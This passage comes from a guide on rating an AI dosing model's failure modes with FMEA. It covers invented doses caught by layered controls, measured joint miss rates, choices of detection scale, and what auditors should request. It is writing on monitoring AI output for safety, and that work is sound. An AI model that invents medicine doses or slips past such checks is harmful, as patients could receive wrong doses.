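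| Effect | A patient receives too much or too little of a medicine |
| Severity (S) | 9 |
| Cause | The model makes up a dose for a medicine that the guides do not cover |
| Prevention control | Refusal training |
| Occurrence (O) | 3 |
| Detection controls | Output filter, withholds automatically (7); grounding check, withholds automatically (7); pharmacist approves every dose (8) |
| Detection (D) | 7 |
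| Action priority | High |
| Remarks | 60 of 1,000 wrong doses passed all three controls: 6.0%, interval 4.6% to 7.7%. Separate miss rates 30%, 16% and 25%. Model versions and thresholds in the test file |
| Action | Pharmacist checks the medicine's name in a second source before seeing the grounding check's verdict |
| Status | Implementation pending |

The status stays "implementation pending" even after the pharmacists have started working in the new way. Omnex allows "completed" only once the team has verified that the action works, which here means testing again with new wrong answers. To keep the upper limit within 5%, no more than 36 of 1,000 wrong answers could get through, and to keep it within 1%, no more than 3.

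### Best control or measured rate in the D box

In the completed row, the best control alone determines D, and the joint miss rate goes in the remarks. Alternatively, the clinic could write its own scale and base D on the upper end of the interval. Both methods give a 7 here, but they respond differently to changes. The table assumes the same 1,000 wrong doses in each case.

| Situation | Joint miss rate and interval | Handbook scale, best control | Clinic's own scale, upper end |
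|---|---|---|---|
| Stack as tested | 6% (4.6% to 7.7%) | 7, High | 7, High |
| Pharmacist's misses halve | 3% (2.0% to 4.3%) | 7, High | 6, Medium |
| Clinic ends the pharmacist's review | 10% (8.2% to 12.0%) | 7, High | 8, High |
| Clinic accepts a 16% miss rate as proven | 6% (4.6% to 7.7%) | 3, Low | 7, High |

In the last situation, the handbook rating drops by four points although every safeguard works as before and nobody has broken a rule.

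Customers and auditors recognise the handbook's rating, the priority table was written for it, and a team can assign it before it has any test data. A supplier whose customer requires the handbook has to use it. The joint rate in the remarks then does not affect the priority, but it gives the team a reason to act on a row marked Low.

A measured D reflects changes to the backups, but the team has to maintain a test set, retest after each relevant change, review the priority table and explain the scale to everyone who reads the worksheet. An old measurement is worse than a 7 assigned without testing, because it looks precise and may describe a model that the supplier has since replaced.

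A clinic that is free to choose and can keep up the testing should use the measured rate. Otherwise, it is better to record the best-control rating and put the joint rate and its date in the remarks. Using the upper end of the interval also gives the team a fair incentive to run larger tests, because a larger test can lower D without any change to the safeguards, and a small test cannot produce a low rating by luck.

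### What an auditor should ask for

The most useful document is the file behind the joint miss rate, with one line for each wrong answer and one column for each control's verdict. An auditor can recount the 60 escapes from it in a few minutes. If the team has only a summary for each control, it has probably multiplied the rates. The auditor should also ask for:

- The definition of the failure, the source of the test answers, and the treatment of cases on which the people labelling them disagreed.
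- The total used for each percentage, which should be the number of wrong doses.
- The treatment of referrals to a person, and what the software does if nobody responds.
- The conditions of the pharmacist's test, including how many correct answers were in the queue and whether the automatic verdicts were visible.
- The model versions and thresholds on the test date, next to those in use on the day of the audit.
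- The results for unfamiliar questions and for correct answers.
- The rating scales, with the limit for "proven" or the rule for values between two steps.

Omnex's list of possible contents for an FMEA report includes the rating tables and the method for setting priorities. Omnex also says that the original S, O and D ratings should remain visible or available in the version history. If D has fallen between two versions, the auditor can ask for the test that justified the change, and a new decision about what counts as proven does not replace that test.
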